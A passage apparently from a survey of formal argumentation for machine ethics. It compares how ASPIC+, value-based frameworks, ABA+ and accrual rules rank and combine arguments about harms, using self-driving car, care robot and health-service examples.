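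A designer can keep the two scales apart by dropping d₁ and making "there is a pedestrian ahead" an uncertain premise. Weakest-link then compares premises with premises and rules with rules. The argument for swerving is weaker on premises but stronger on rules, so neither argument is weaker overall and they are deadlocked. The same doubt about the same sensor therefore leads to different results depending on how the designer writes it down:

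| Principle | Doubt as a rule | Doubt as a premise |
|---|---|---|
| Last-link | Swerve | Swerve |
| Weakest-link, elitist | Stay | Deadlock |
| Weakest-link, democratic | Swerve | Deadlock |

### Which principle suits moral arguments

*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* discusses two examples with the same structure as the sensor case. In one, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring is presumably misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but another rule protects professors from losing access. The rule about denying access for misbehaviour has the highest priority, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour has the lowest. The professor loses access under last-link but not under weakest-link. Some researchers prefer the last-link result because the conflict is between the two rules about access, and whether snoring counts as misbehaviour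 is a separate matter.

In the other example, a person born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and therefore presumably likes whisky. The same person loves fitness, so presumably does not like whisky. Weakest-link seems better here, because doubt about whether the person is Scottish should weaken the conclusion that they like whisky. The tutorial suggests that last-link may suit legal and other normative reasoning, while weakest-link may suit reasoning about facts.

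The argument for swerving contains both kinds of reasoning, since d₁ concerns a fact and d₂ concerns what to do. Last-link suits d₂ but does not take d₁ into account. On its own, it would make the car swerve into the barrier even if 99 of every 100 sensor reports were false.

Doubts about facts can still affect the verdict under last-link if they are expressed as a separate attack. For example, a camera might show an empty road, which contradicts the conclusion of d₁. ASPIC+ compares arguments at the point where they conflict, so the program compares the camera's reliability with the sensor's. Severity does not affect this comparison. If the camera is more reliable, the claim that there is a pedestrian fails, and so does the argument for swerving, which depends on it.

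If the camera and the sensor are equally reliable, the program may reach no verdict. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, describe a legal case with this problem. Doctors are liable for harm to a patient unless they were not negligent, and this exception outranks the general rule. The ranking does not settle the case, however, because conflicting evidence about whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines leaves it unclear whether the exception applies. Calegari and Sartor place the burden of persuasion on the doctor, who loses if the doubt remains. A car's designer could likewise place the burden on the claim that the road is clear, so that the car swerves when the evidence is balanced.

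If a car has only one sensor, there is no camera reading to conflict with the sensor's. The designer could then add an undercut, such as "if the sensor's confidence is below 20%, d₁ does not apply". In ASPIC+, undercuts succeed regardless of priorities. The right threshold presumably depends on how severe the harm would be, since it makes sense to act on weaker evidence to prevent a death than to prevent a scratch. Severity would then affect the factual part of the argument too.

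Sometimes both arguments depend on the same weak rule. If one sensor detects both the pedestrian and the barrier, for example, that rule may be that the sensor is working. Neither argument is then weaker under elitist weakest-link, because neither contains a rule that ranks below every rule in the other. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) uses a version of weakest-link that ignores shared rules. Under this version, d₂ and d₃ would determine which argument is weaker, and the car would swerve.

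*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) gives weights to facts instead of moral principles. An attack has the weight of the least weighty fact behind it. Principles have infinite weight, so they never determine the minimum. If the report of a pedestrian has a weight of 2 and the damage to the car has a weight of 9, the attack on staying in the lane has a weight of 2 and the attack on swerving has a weight of 9. The user sets a budget, and the system may disregard attacks up to that weight. With a budget of 2, it could disregard the attack on staying in the lane but not the attack on swerving.

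This avoids ranking the principles in advance, but if the weights represent reliability, they don't reflect that a death is worse than a damaged car. Baldi and colleagues leave the final choice to the user, who must then compare the harms.

### A contractualist framework

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues apply last-link to moral disagreements between people. They recommend treating all non-moral facts as certain, so that only moral claims are open to dispute. Comparing the last rules is then enough, because the earlier steps of an argument are certain and have no moral weight. This leaves the sensor problem unsolved, since something else has to establish whether there is a pedestrian before the moral reasoning starts.

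The framework follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which restricts the reasons people can give for or against an action. A reason must concern the interests of someone the action affects. It must also be one individual's reason, so people can object that an action would harm them, but not that it would harm someone else, and nobody can add up the complaints of several people. Finally, it must be generic, meaning that anyone in a similar position could raise it.

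Values such as privacy and wellbeing make the reasons generic, and weights represent how much they matter to each person. The function ValProp(α, v, p) gives how much person α thinks that fact p promotes or violates value v. A reason enters the debate only if its weight reaches the minimum set by another function, ValLimit(α, v).

The program then builds arguments that conclude either a ("do the action") or ¬a ("do not do it"). Each argument should contain only one moral reason, and that reason's weight goes to the argument's top rule, the last rule it uses. Neither a nor ¬a can be a premise of a further rule, since the verdict could otherwise become part of the reasoning that produced it.

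When two arguments conflict, the program ranks them using the last-link principle with the elitist comparison. The democratic comparison would give the same result because each argument has only one top rule. The number of arguments on each side makes no difference, so ten reasons with a weight of 2 cannot defeat one with a weight of 3.

In the paper's worked example, a home assistant knows that a person, α, has secretly smoked a cigarette. Another person, β, who may be α's partner, is talking to the assistant, and it has to decide whether to disclose the secret. The minimum weight is 2 for both people and both values, and the weights are:

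| Value | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

Four rules connect these weights to the decision:

- r₁: if x owns the information and is not the one receiving it, x has a privacy concern.
- r₂: if x has a privacy concern and finds the information sensitive, do not disclose it.
- r₃: if x owns the information and has consented to disclosure, r₂ does not apply.
- r₄: if x is receiving the information and it matters for x's autonomy, disclose it.

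The information belongs to α, who has not consented, so r₁ and r₂ produce an argument against disclosure with a weight of 3. Knowing about the cigarette would help β make better-informed choices, so r₄ produces an argument for disclosure with a weight of 2. The other two weights have no effect, because β's interest in privacy falls below the minimum and α's interest in autonomy supports no argument when α is not receiving the information. The privacy argument defeats the autonomy argument, so the assistant keeps the secret.

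If β's autonomy had a weight of 3, the arguments would be deadlocked, and if it had a weight of 4, the assistant would disclose the secret. If α had consented, r₃ would undercut the privacy argument and the weights would not matter.

The verdict depends on comparing one person's 3 with another person's 2, so the weights have to mean the same for both. They also measure how strongly people feel about an effect, which can differ from how severe it is. Someone who cared little about a serious injury would have only a weak argument against it. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually set the weights or infer them from the context. A designer could base them on a ranking of harms instead of people's feelings.

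They acknowledge several limitations. The program gives its verdict in one step, whereas people negotiating can challenge each other and revise their positions. It also evaluates one action at a time and does not account for the cumulative effect of several decisions. The link between the weights and Scanlon's theory remains informal, because the framework does not explain why a person whose reason has the lower weight could not reasonably reject the outcome. People could also manipulate the ordering, because it depends on their own preferences.

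Reasoning in ASPIC+ can also take a lot of computation. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest building only the arguments that a situation requires, perhaps with the help of a large language model, but they have not analysed how well this would scale. Comparing arguments that combine several moral reasons would require a more sophisticated method.

Finally, the program uses only the values it is given. The cigarette example leaves out health for simplicity, so the assistant would keep the secret even if smoking were especially dangerous for α.

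## From stronger arguments to a verdict

A program uses the relative strength of the arguments to work out which attacks succeed. Researchers call a successful attack a defeat. The program then computes an extension from the defeats alone, using the procedures that Dung designed for attacks.

### When an attack becomes a defeat

In the preference-based frameworks that Amgoud and Cayrol introduced, the rule is:

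A defeats B exactly when A attacks B and B is not strictly stronger than A.

If two arguments attack each other and are equally strong, both attacks succeed and the tie remains. The same happens if the ranking does not compare them.

A value-based framework gives each argument A a value, val(A), and adds an audience, which is a ranking of the values. An audience can be one person or a group that shares the ranking. The rule becomes:

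A defeats B for an audience exactly when A attacks B and the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A).

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) calls the resulting network of arguments a "defeat graph". The arguments and attacks are the same for every audience, but each has its own defeat graph.

To apply this to severity, a designer can treat each degree of harm as a separate value, such as "five deaths" and "one death".

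Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, give an example with six arguments about a city development project. Arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. There are six attacks: a attacks d and e, b attacks a, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c. For an audience that puts sustainability first and traffic last, d's attack on b and f's attack on c fail. Nothing then defeats b, c or f, so the audience accepts them. It rejects a because b defeats it, and d because c defeats it. It also accepts e, since e's only attacker is a, which it has rejected.

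### When a ranking gives exactly one verdict

A program that finds several extensions still has to choose between them, so it helps to know when a ranking leaves only one. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, and that it is not empty, if every cycle of attacks contains arguments with at least two different values. A cycle is a chain of attacks that returns to its starting point, as when two arguments attack each other.

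The proof shows that the ranking breaks every cycle that contains at least two values. Let v be the value in the cycle that the audience ranks lowest. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with value v attacks an argument with a different value. That value ranks higher, so the attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

In a finite framework without cycles, at least one argument is undefeated, and the same is true of the arguments that remain after the program has settled some. The procedure for the grounded extension can therefore settle every argument without making a choice. The grounded extension is then the only preferred extension, so a cautious program and a bold one reach the same verdict.

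The proof assumes that the audience ranks every pair of values in the cycle. Kim and colleagues make this explicit by requiring a total order. If the audience leaves two values unranked, attacks between them succeed in both directions and a cycle can remain.

When severity orders the arguments, the condition fails if the conflicting harms are equally bad, such as when there is one person on each of the trolley's tracks. In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, where the agent's ranking of values is a total preorder, cycles of defeat can only occur among arguments whose values are the same or ranked equally. Bench-Capon regards a single-valued cycle as a sure sign of flawed reasoning and thinks people should resolve such dilemmas before they argue about what to do. This view seems too strong for conflicts between harms. If two patients will die without the last ventilator, the arguments for treating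 each can be equally strong without anyone having made a mistake.

Some arguments are accepted under every ranking of the values, and Bench-Capon calls these objectively acceptable. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, where A has one value and B and C share another. Without values, the program can't accept any of the three. If A's value ranks higher, C's attack on A fails, so the program accepts A. If the other value ranks higher, A's attack on B fails, so B defeats C and the program again accepts A. In the city example, e and f are objectively acceptable.

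Computing the verdict for a single ranking of values is quick. But a designer who is unsure of the ranking would want to know which verdicts do not depend on it, and checking this can take a long time. Ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and Kim and colleagues report that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

### A car with three options

Suppose a self-driving car cannot stop in time. Going straight will kill one person, going left will seriously injure three people, and going right will wreck an empty parked car. The designer ranks one death as worse than three serious injuries, and both as worse than property damage.

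The program builds one argument for each option: S for straight, L for left and R for right. An argument is stronger if its option leads to less severe harm, so R is stronger than L and L is stronger than S. Building an argument for preferring each option to each of the others would give the same verdict but require six arguments instead of three.

The car can take only one option, so each argument attacks the other two. Three of the six attacks succeed:

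- R defeats L, because property damage is less severe than three serious injuries.
- R defeats S, because property damage is less severe than a death.
- L defeats S, because three serious injuries are less severe than a death.

No argument defeats R, so R enters the grounded extension at the first step. R defeats both L and S, which keeps them out. The grounded extension is {R}, and the car goes right.

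Suppose the car's camera detects a truck blocking the right-hand road. R depends on the defeasible inference that the car can use this road because the map shows it. Let B be the argument that this inference does not apply because a truck is in the way.

B is an undercut, so in ASPIC+ its attack succeeds whatever the ranking. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) calls such attacks "preference-independent". B is not an argument that going right would be worse than going left, so the low severity of property damage does not count against it.

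Kim and colleagues describe a labelling method that makes the new result easy to compute. An argument is IN if every argument that defeats it is OUT, and OUT if at least one argument that defeats it is IN.

| Argument | Defeated by | Label, road open | Label, road blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Nothing | Not present | IN |
| R | B, if present | IN | OUT |
| L | R | OUT | IN |
| S | R and L | OUT | OUT |

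The grounded extension is now {B, L}, so the car goes left. R still defeats L, but B defeats R and so defends L. Researchers call this reinstatement. S is not reinstated, because L still defeats it.

No preference can cancel B's attack, but another argument can still defeat B. For example, if a later image shows the truck driving away, an argument based on that image can attack B's premise. If this attack succeeds, R is reinstated and the car goes right.

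Value-based frameworks do not distinguish undercuts from other attacks. Bench-Capon instead treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest. For example, one objection to Hal taking insulin from Carla's house is that he endangers her life. The fact that Carla has plenty of insulin defeats this objection, even for an audience that otherwise ranks life highest. If B were treated as a fact, the car would also go left.

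Both methods treat a false factual claim the same as a true one. A false report of a truck would make the car injure three people instead of wrecking a parked car, unless another argument defeated the report.

### When both sides of a conflict survive

The arguments for the three options all attack each other, so when a weaker argument's attack on a stronger one fails, the stronger argument's attack still prevents both from being accepted together. If only the weaker argument attacks, both could be accepted despite their conflict.

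*An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2024) describes how researchers came to see accepting conflicting arguments as a fault of preference-based frameworks. In one of its examples, A attacks B, B attacks C, and B is stronger than both, so A's attack on B fails. If the program deletes that attack, nothing defeats A or B, and the program accepts both even though they conflict.

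The same thing can happen with instructions to a car. Suppose a designer writes two defeasible rules and one strict rule:

- Defeasible: if there is a pedestrian ahead, swerve.
- Defeasible: if swerving will damage the car, stay in the lane.
- Strict: if the car stays in its lane, it does not swerve.

The first rule gives an argument for swerving. The other two give an argument for staying in the lane and therefore not swerving. This second argument attacks the first. The argument for swerving does not attack back, because "do not swerve" is the conclusion of a strict step and ASPIC+ does not allow attacks on such conclusions. Preventing a death outranks preventing damage, so the only attack fails. The program then accepts that the car should swerve, that it should stay in its lane and that it should not swerve.

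*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* illustrates the problem with a man who wears a ring, so he is presumably married, and loves parties, so he is presumably a bachelor. If the only strict rule is that married people are not bachelors, a program can conclude both that he is a bachelor and that he is not.

Accepting two conflicting arguments can be reasonable. Bench-Capon defines "conflict-free" so that a set can contain an attack if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher than the attacker's. In one version of the insulin case, an audience that ranks life above property accepts both that Hal was justified in taking the insulin and the objection that infringing someone's property rights is wrong. People often reason like this, since an action can be justified overall and still wrong somebody. But if the arguments conclude with instructions, the car needs a single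 instruction it can follow.

### Four ways to treat a failed attack

Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, compare four ways of turning attacks into defeats. All four give the same result when two arguments attack each other, because only the stronger argument's attack remains. They differ when a weaker argument W attacks a stronger argument T and T does not attack back:

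| Method | Resulting defeats | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the failed attack | None | W and T |
| Delete it only if the attacks are mutual | W defeats T | W |
| Reverse it | T defeats W | T |
| Keep it and add the reverse | W and T defeat each other | A tie |

Only the first method lets the program accept both W and T. The second avoids this by letting the weaker argument win, which makes the ranking pointless in such cases. The fourth leaves the problem that the ranking was supposed to solve. Only the third, reversal, gives the verdict the ranking supports, so in the swerving example the car would swerve.

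Reversal can cause serious errors with factual objections, though. The argument that a truck is blocking the road attacks the argument for going right, which does not attack back. If a designer ranked the argument for going right higher, reversal would turn the attack around and make the program reject the report of the truck. A designer who uses reversal therefore has to keep such objections out of the ranking or put them at the top.

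Zaninotto and colleagues also study the opposite problem, where a designer knows which arguments a program should accept and asks whether any ranking would produce that result. In most of the cases they consider, an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time, which is usually reasonably fast in practice. If the designer wants the program to accept two arguments, one of which attacks the other, no ranking can achieve this under reversal, but some can under deletion.

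### Reversal in ABA+

Čyras and Toni (2016) developed ABA+, a system that builds reversal into the definition of attack. It extends assumption-based argumentation, in which all rules are strict and the uncertainty lies in a set of assumptions. Each assumption has a contrary, a statement that conflicts with it. One set of assumptions attacks another if it implies the contrary of an assumption in the other set.

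ABA+ adds a ranking of the assumptions. Suppose set X implies the contrary of an assumption β in set Y:

- If the derivation uses no assumption that ranks below β, X attacks Y as usual.
- If it uses at least one assumption that ranks below β, Y attacks X instead.

In an example from the paper, Zed hears two predictions about a Dutch referendum on leaving the European Union. Ann says the Dutch would vote to leave, and Bob says they would vote to stay. Zed trusts Bob more, so the attack from trusting Ann to trusting Bob reverses, and the program accepts only Bob's prediction.

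Čyras and Toni prove that a set of assumptions is conflict-free in ABA+ exactly when it is conflict-free with the ranking ignored. The ranking can therefore change the direction of a conflict but cannot remove it, and two assumptions that attack each other never belong to the same extension.

Reversal has a drawback when several assumptions attack together. Čyras and Toni give an abstract example with three assumptions, which we can illustrate with a car taking a patient to hospital. The car should avoid scratches (α), keep clear of a pedestrian (β) and arrive in time (γ). It can achieve any two of these but not all three. Suppose the designer writes only one rule, that α and γ together imply the contrary of β, and ranks β and γ equally, with α below both.

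The attack from {α, γ} on β uses α, which ranks below β, so it reverses. β then attacks the pair {α, γ}, but neither α nor γ on its own. Nothing attacks any of the three assumptions individually, yet the program cannot accept all three. As a result, there is no complete extension (a set that defends itself and contains everything it defends). The two preferred extensions are {β, γ} and {α, β}. In the second, the car arrives late at the hospital to avoid a scratch.

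Čyras and Toni solve this with a condition they call weak contraposition. Here it requires a second rule, that β and γ together imply the contrary of α. The set {β, γ} then attacks α directly and becomes the only preferred extension, so the car accepts the scratch. In effect, the designer has to state explicitly that the car should give up its lowest-ranked aim.

### The conditions in ASPIC+

Deletion is still the most common method, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022), and ASPIC+ uses it. ASPIC+ imposes conditions on the rules and on the ranking of arguments to prevent contradictions.

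One condition is that strict rules must also work in reverse. If the designer includes "if the car stays in its lane, it does not swerve", they must also include "if the car swerves, it does not stay in its lane". The designer's second rule extends the argument for swerving to the conclusion that the car does not stay in its lane. The extended argument attacks the defeasible step that led to staying, and under last-link the attack succeeds because preventing a death outranks preventing damage. The program now accepts only the argument for swerving.

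The ASPIC+ tutorial shows that allowing attacks on the conclusions of strict steps leads to a different contradiction. If the two defeasible rules had equal priority, "swerve" could defeat "do not swerve" and "stay in the lane" could defeat "do not stay in the lane". The program could then accept both "swerve" and "stay in the lane" while rejecting what strictly follows from each.

ASPIC+ also has to compare arguments at the point where they conflict. If a more reliable camera contradicts the car's pedestrian sensor, the program has to compare the camera's argument with the sensor's argument that there is a pedestrian. If it instead compared the camera's argument with the whole argument for swerving, the camera's attack might fail because of the rule about preventing a death. The program would then accept that the car should swerve for a pedestrian while rejecting the claim that there is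 one.

The ranking of arguments must be what the tutorial calls "reasonable". This essentially means that it meets three conditions:

- Arguments with only certain premises and strict rules are stronger than all others.
- An argument's strength depends only on its uncertain premises and defeasible rules.
- The ranking contains no cycles, and if argument X is weaker than Y, so is one of the largest uncertain parts of X.

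Last-link and weakest-link both satisfy these conditions. If the certain premises are also consistent, ASPIC+ guarantees that the accepted conclusions do not contradict each other, even after the program adds everything that strictly follows from them. It also guarantees that the program never accepts an argument while rejecting part of it. If there are neither strict rules nor certain premises, these guarantees hold for any ranking.

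The second condition limits how a designer can use severity, because an argument's strength should not change when it is extended without a new defeasible rule or uncertain premise. Ranking arguments by all the harms that appear in them would violate this condition. For example, suppose an argument for the conclusion that a bus will overturn is extended with a strict rule that its thirty passengers will then be in danger. The extended argument would rank as stronger because it includes more harm, even though the added rule is strict. The designer can avoid this problem by attaching each harm to the defeasible rule that recommends an action.

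### Tolerating some conflict

The systems described so far are designed to remove conflict. The weighted assumption-based argumentation of Baldi and colleagues can instead tolerate some of it, because the user's budget lets the program disregard some attacks.

In their example, a care robot brings medication to a patient, who refuses it. The severity of the patient's physical condition is 9 out of 10, and the mental risk is 8 out of 10. The program's two assumptions are that it should respect autonomy and that it should act beneficently. Beneficence and the health risk support giving the medication, while autonomy and the refusal support not giving it.

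Without weights, the program finds two extensions. One contains beneficence and recommends giving the medication, and the other contains autonomy and recommends withholding it. If the patient does not refuse, the program finds a single extension containing both principles, and the robot gives the medication.

Baldi and colleagues then give the health risk a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. Both attacks depend on both facts, so both get the lower weight, 7. Disregarding several attacks requires a budget at least equal to the weight of the heaviest one, so disregarding both requires 7, not 14. With a budget of 7, the program finds a third extension that contains both principles but recommends both giving and not giving the medication. No robot could act on both recommendations, but the result shows a human operator how much conflict they would have to tolerate to keep both principles.

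The two attacks have equal weight, so they don't determine which principle should prevail. Baldi and colleagues therefore compare the weights of the actions. Giving the medication has a weight of 7 and not giving it has a weight of 9, so the system slightly favours respecting the refusal, although an operator can override this.

The comparison puts the size of a health risk and the firmness of a refusal on the same scale, and it is unclear why a firm refusal should count for more than a serious risk. The result also depends on the exact weight given to the risk. Baldi and colleagues assume a weight of 7, but earlier in the same paper they mention a separate risk-assessment system that rates the risk at 95% for a patient with the same two scores. With a weight of 9.5, the recommendation would be to give the medication.

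## Many smaller harms against one greater harm

To compare two arguments by severity, a program needs information about how bad the harm in each one is. Ranking death above injury is not enough when one argument is based on a single death and the other on a thousand injuries, because that ranking only compares one death with one injury.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, uses two questions to bring out how people disagree about such cases. A health service can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent N others from becoming paraplegic. Is there any number N for which it should prevent the paraplegias? The other question replaces paraplegia with a mild headache that lasts a day. He reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list:

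| Can enough paraplegias outweigh the death? | Can enough headaches outweigh it? | Position | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Harms add up | 4.1% |
| No | No | Only the strongest individual claim counts | 31.2% |
| Yes | No | Smaller harms count if they are close enough in severity | 63.9% |

Voorhoeve thinks people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of the general public's views.

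### Adding the harms up

The main argument for adding harms across people is that everyone's well-being matters equally. If sparing one person a headache has some value, sparing a second person has just as much, so sparing N people is N times as important as sparing one. Enough headaches will therefore outweigh a death, as with injuries on a numerical scale.

Another argument works by small steps. Many people would agree that some number of paraplegias is worse than one death. They might also agree that some much larger number of lost hands is worse than those paraplegias, and so on through broken fingers down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches must be worse than a death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject either a step or transitivity.

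In *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, Kelleher (2014) reports that most consequentialists accept full aggregation, which would permit letting someone die to cure enough headaches. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off raises the number of headaches required but does not avoid this result.

Public health systems also seem to add up harms. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that they all treat minor ailments with money that could have gone to treating life-threatening ones. Voorhoeve replies that a cold sometimes turns into a dangerous lung infection, and that taxpayers may contribute more to a service that also treats minor ailments. When the two kinds of treatment did compete for money in Oregon in 1990, officials recommended on grounds of cost-effectiveness that capping teeth should take priority over treating terminal appendicitis, and the proposal caused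 public outrage.

Adding up harms can also seem wrong when they are all equally severe. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* describes a hospital robot that can resuscitate a patient but will then be unable to return to its charging station. If other patients are likely to need resuscitation later, the robot may save more lives on average by leaving to recharge. The paper argues that it should stay, mainly because people would not trust a robot that left the patient.

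A designer can make an argumentation system add harms together by putting everyone who would suffer under an option into one argument and basing its strength on the total harm. Argument D in the trolley problem does this by including all five deaths in a single premise.

### Comparing one person with one person

The philosopher John Taurek (1977) rejected this kind of addition in *Should the Numbers Count?* In his main example, a drug can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. He argued that five deaths are five separate losses, and that nobody suffers a loss five times as great as the one person's. Henning (2023) notes that some other critics of aggregation deny that one must save the larger group.

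In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that a technician called Jones is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon's contractualism does not let the viewers add up their complaints, and Jones's complaint is stronger than any single viewer's, so Scanlon thinks that one should rescue Jones however many people are watching.

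Scanlon doesn't accept Taurek's coin flip, however. If one person is in danger on one side and two on the other, he thinks the additional person should break the tie, because otherwise the decision would be the same as if that person were not there.

A system that builds a separate argument for each person compares people one at a time by default, as the contractualist framework does. Suppose a designer splits D into five arguments, D₁ to D₅, one for each person on the main track. Each attacks N, the argument against diverting, and N attacks each of them. Every argument is now based on one death, so all the attacks succeed. The grounded extension is empty, and the preferred extensions are {D₁, D₂, D₃, D₄, D₅} and {N}. The trolley problem is deadlocked again, although the facts and the ranking of harms have not changed. A designer who agrees with Scanlon has to add a rule for breaking such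 ties.

The same approach requires saving one person from death rather than a million from paraplegia, since no single case of paraplegia is as bad as a death. Most of Voorhoeve's respondents rejected this.

### Combining arguments for the same conclusion

If a designer wants to keep a separate argument for each person but let the numbers count, the program has to combine the arguments. Researchers call this accrual. Bench-Capon and Prakken (2006), in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, attach a label to each conclusion that lists the premises behind it. "Divert, because Ann will die" and "divert, because Ben will die" are then two different labelled conclusions. An accrual rule collects the labelled versions and infers the conclusion without a label:

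φ with label l₁, …, φ with label lₙ ⇒ φ

If a set of reasons accrues, another rule undercuts any argument that accrues only some of them, so that the program uses all the available reasons. This rule is necessary because reasons can weaken each other. For instance, heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but rain on a hot day can be pleasant.

Bench-Capon and Prakken's example is a judge who has to punish an offender and also cares about deterrence, rehabilitation and protecting the public. The program accrues the arguments for each sentence and records which values it promotes and demotes:

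| Sentence | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Punishment, deterrence, protection | Rehabilitation |
| Fine | Punishment, deterrence | None |
| Community service | Punishment, rehabilitation | Deterrence |

If rehabilitation matters more than deterrence and protection together, community service defeats prison. The judge then has to decide whether promoting rehabilitation while somewhat weakening deterrence is better than promoting deterrence. If so, the program accepts community service, and if not, it accepts the fine. If the judge has no preference, there are two preferred extensions, and the judge has to choose between them outside the system.

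Accrual therefore does not determine how much several reasons weigh together. Bench-Capon and Prakken leave that to the designer, who could add up the harms, consider only the worst one or do something in between. The program also records values as sets, so saving five people promotes "life" only once. To make the number of people count, the designer has to treat each person's survival as a separate value, which the system allows.

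Any ordering the designer chooses must be a preorder, and therefore transitive. Limited aggregation, which most of the respondents' answers fit, has trouble meeting this condition.

### Counting only harms that are close enough

Scanlon himself suggested that a lesser harm can be serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one, in which case the numbers on each side matter. Voorhoeve turned this idea into a principle in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and called it Aggregate Relevant Claims. In simplified form, it has three parts:

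- A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
- A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
- One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve decides what is "strong enough" by asking when a person may prevent a harm to themselves instead of a greater harm to a stranger. Suppose someone can use their own money either to prevent their own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. They may choose to prevent the paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death. They may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are not relevant to death, however many people would suffer them.

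John Halstead objects that this looks designed to give the desired answers. Voorhoeve replies that fitting people's considered judgements is part of what justifies a moral principle, and that his test also has an independent basis. When a claim fails the test, even the person who has it could not reasonably put it first, so everyone can agree that the stronger claim should take priority in a one-to-one comparison.

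A program's designer would have to apply the test to every pair of harms in advance. People disagree about how far someone may favour themselves over a stranger, so they would also disagree about which harms are relevant.

### Three arguments in a ring

The trouble with transitivity appears when there are three options. The following case adapts one of Voorhoeve's, which involves severed fingers instead of lost hands. A health service can do only one of three things, and the program has an argument for each:

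- Argument A: save one person from death.
- Argument P: save a thousand people from paraplegia.
- Argument H: save a billion people from losing a hand.

Suppose that paraplegia is relevant to death, and that a lost hand is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. Suppose also that a thousand paraplegias are enough to outweigh one death, and that a billion lost hands are enough to outweigh the thousand paraplegias. The death still outweighs any number of lost hands.

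The three arguments all attack each other because the service can choose only one option. In each pair, the attack from the weaker argument fails, which leaves three defeats:

defeats = {(P, A), (H, P), (A, H)}

The program cannot accept any two of the arguments together, because one would defeat the other. It cannot accept one alone either. To accept A, for example, it would have to defend A against P, but only H defeats P, and A defeats H. The same reasoning rules out accepting P or H alone.

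The only admissible set is therefore the empty one. In the original trolley tie, a bold program could choose between two preferred extensions, but here it accepts no arguments. If it acts only when it has a verdict, none of the three groups gets help. A ranking of values is guaranteed to produce exactly one preferred extension only if every cycle has a lowest-ranked value, and this cycle has none.

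Voorhoeve's principle avoids the ring if the program applies it to all three options at once. The lost hands are then irrelevant beside a death, so the program drops H. P defeats A, and the service saves the thousand people from paraplegia. The ring arises only when the program compares the options in pairs, but that is how argumentation systems normally determine which attacks succeed.

The program also has to settle the facts before it decides which claims are relevant. Suppose it drops H and then learns that the medicine for the dying person has spoiled. This undercuts A, so the lost hands now compete only with paraplegia. The program then has to restore H, which defeats P, and its decision changes even though it was not going to choose A.

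Alastair Norcross, Derek Parfit and Halstead consider this a serious objection. A follower of Voorhoeve would have to find out whether the dying person can be saved, despite knowing that they will not save that person whatever the answer. It also seems odd that respect for the dying person should require helping the people with paraplegia instead of those who would lose a hand.

Voorhoeve answers with an example. A woman with a spare room decides not to take in an asylum seeker, which would be generous but is not her duty. An old acquaintance, whom she once promised to host, then asks to stay. She may not break the promise just to protect her privacy, but she may break it to house the asylum seeker. Since she now has to share her home either way, she prefers to do more good and takes in the asylum seeker. The acquaintance's request changes what she should do even though she turns him down,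 so if she is unsure whether he asked, she should check.

The example shows that this pattern of choice can be reasonable. But a program that follows it cannot calculate the strength of an argument once and store it, because the strength depends on which other options are available.

### Groups with mixed harms

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds such replies convincing but raises a different problem. In Voorhoeve's examples, everyone in a group suffers the same harm. In real groups, people suffer different harms, and even those with the same illness do not all suffer equally.

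Suppose a lifeboat can reach either a hundred people who face mild impairments or ten who face severe ones. Tomlin assumes that the hundred mild impairments outweigh the ten severe ones, so the crew heads for the hundred. He also assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and that mild impairments are irrelevant to death. The crew then learns that someone in the larger group is dying. If the program measures relevance against the strongest claim on either side, the mild impairments no longer count, leaving one death against ten severe impairments. The crew must then turn around and rescue the ten, even though the larger group is now known to face a greater harm than before.

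The program could instead compare each claim only with claims on the other side. Suppose that ten severe impairments in group B narrowly outweigh one death in group A. Someone with a mild impairment then joins A, and a billion people with the same impairment join B. The mild impairment in A counts because it is compared with severe impairments, but the billion in B do not count because they are compared with a death. The one added claim in A can therefore tip the decision to A, despite the billion added to B.

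An accrual rule lets an extra reason weaken a case only if the reasons affect each other, as heat and rain do. In the lifeboat example, the dying person's presence does not make anyone else's impairment less bad.

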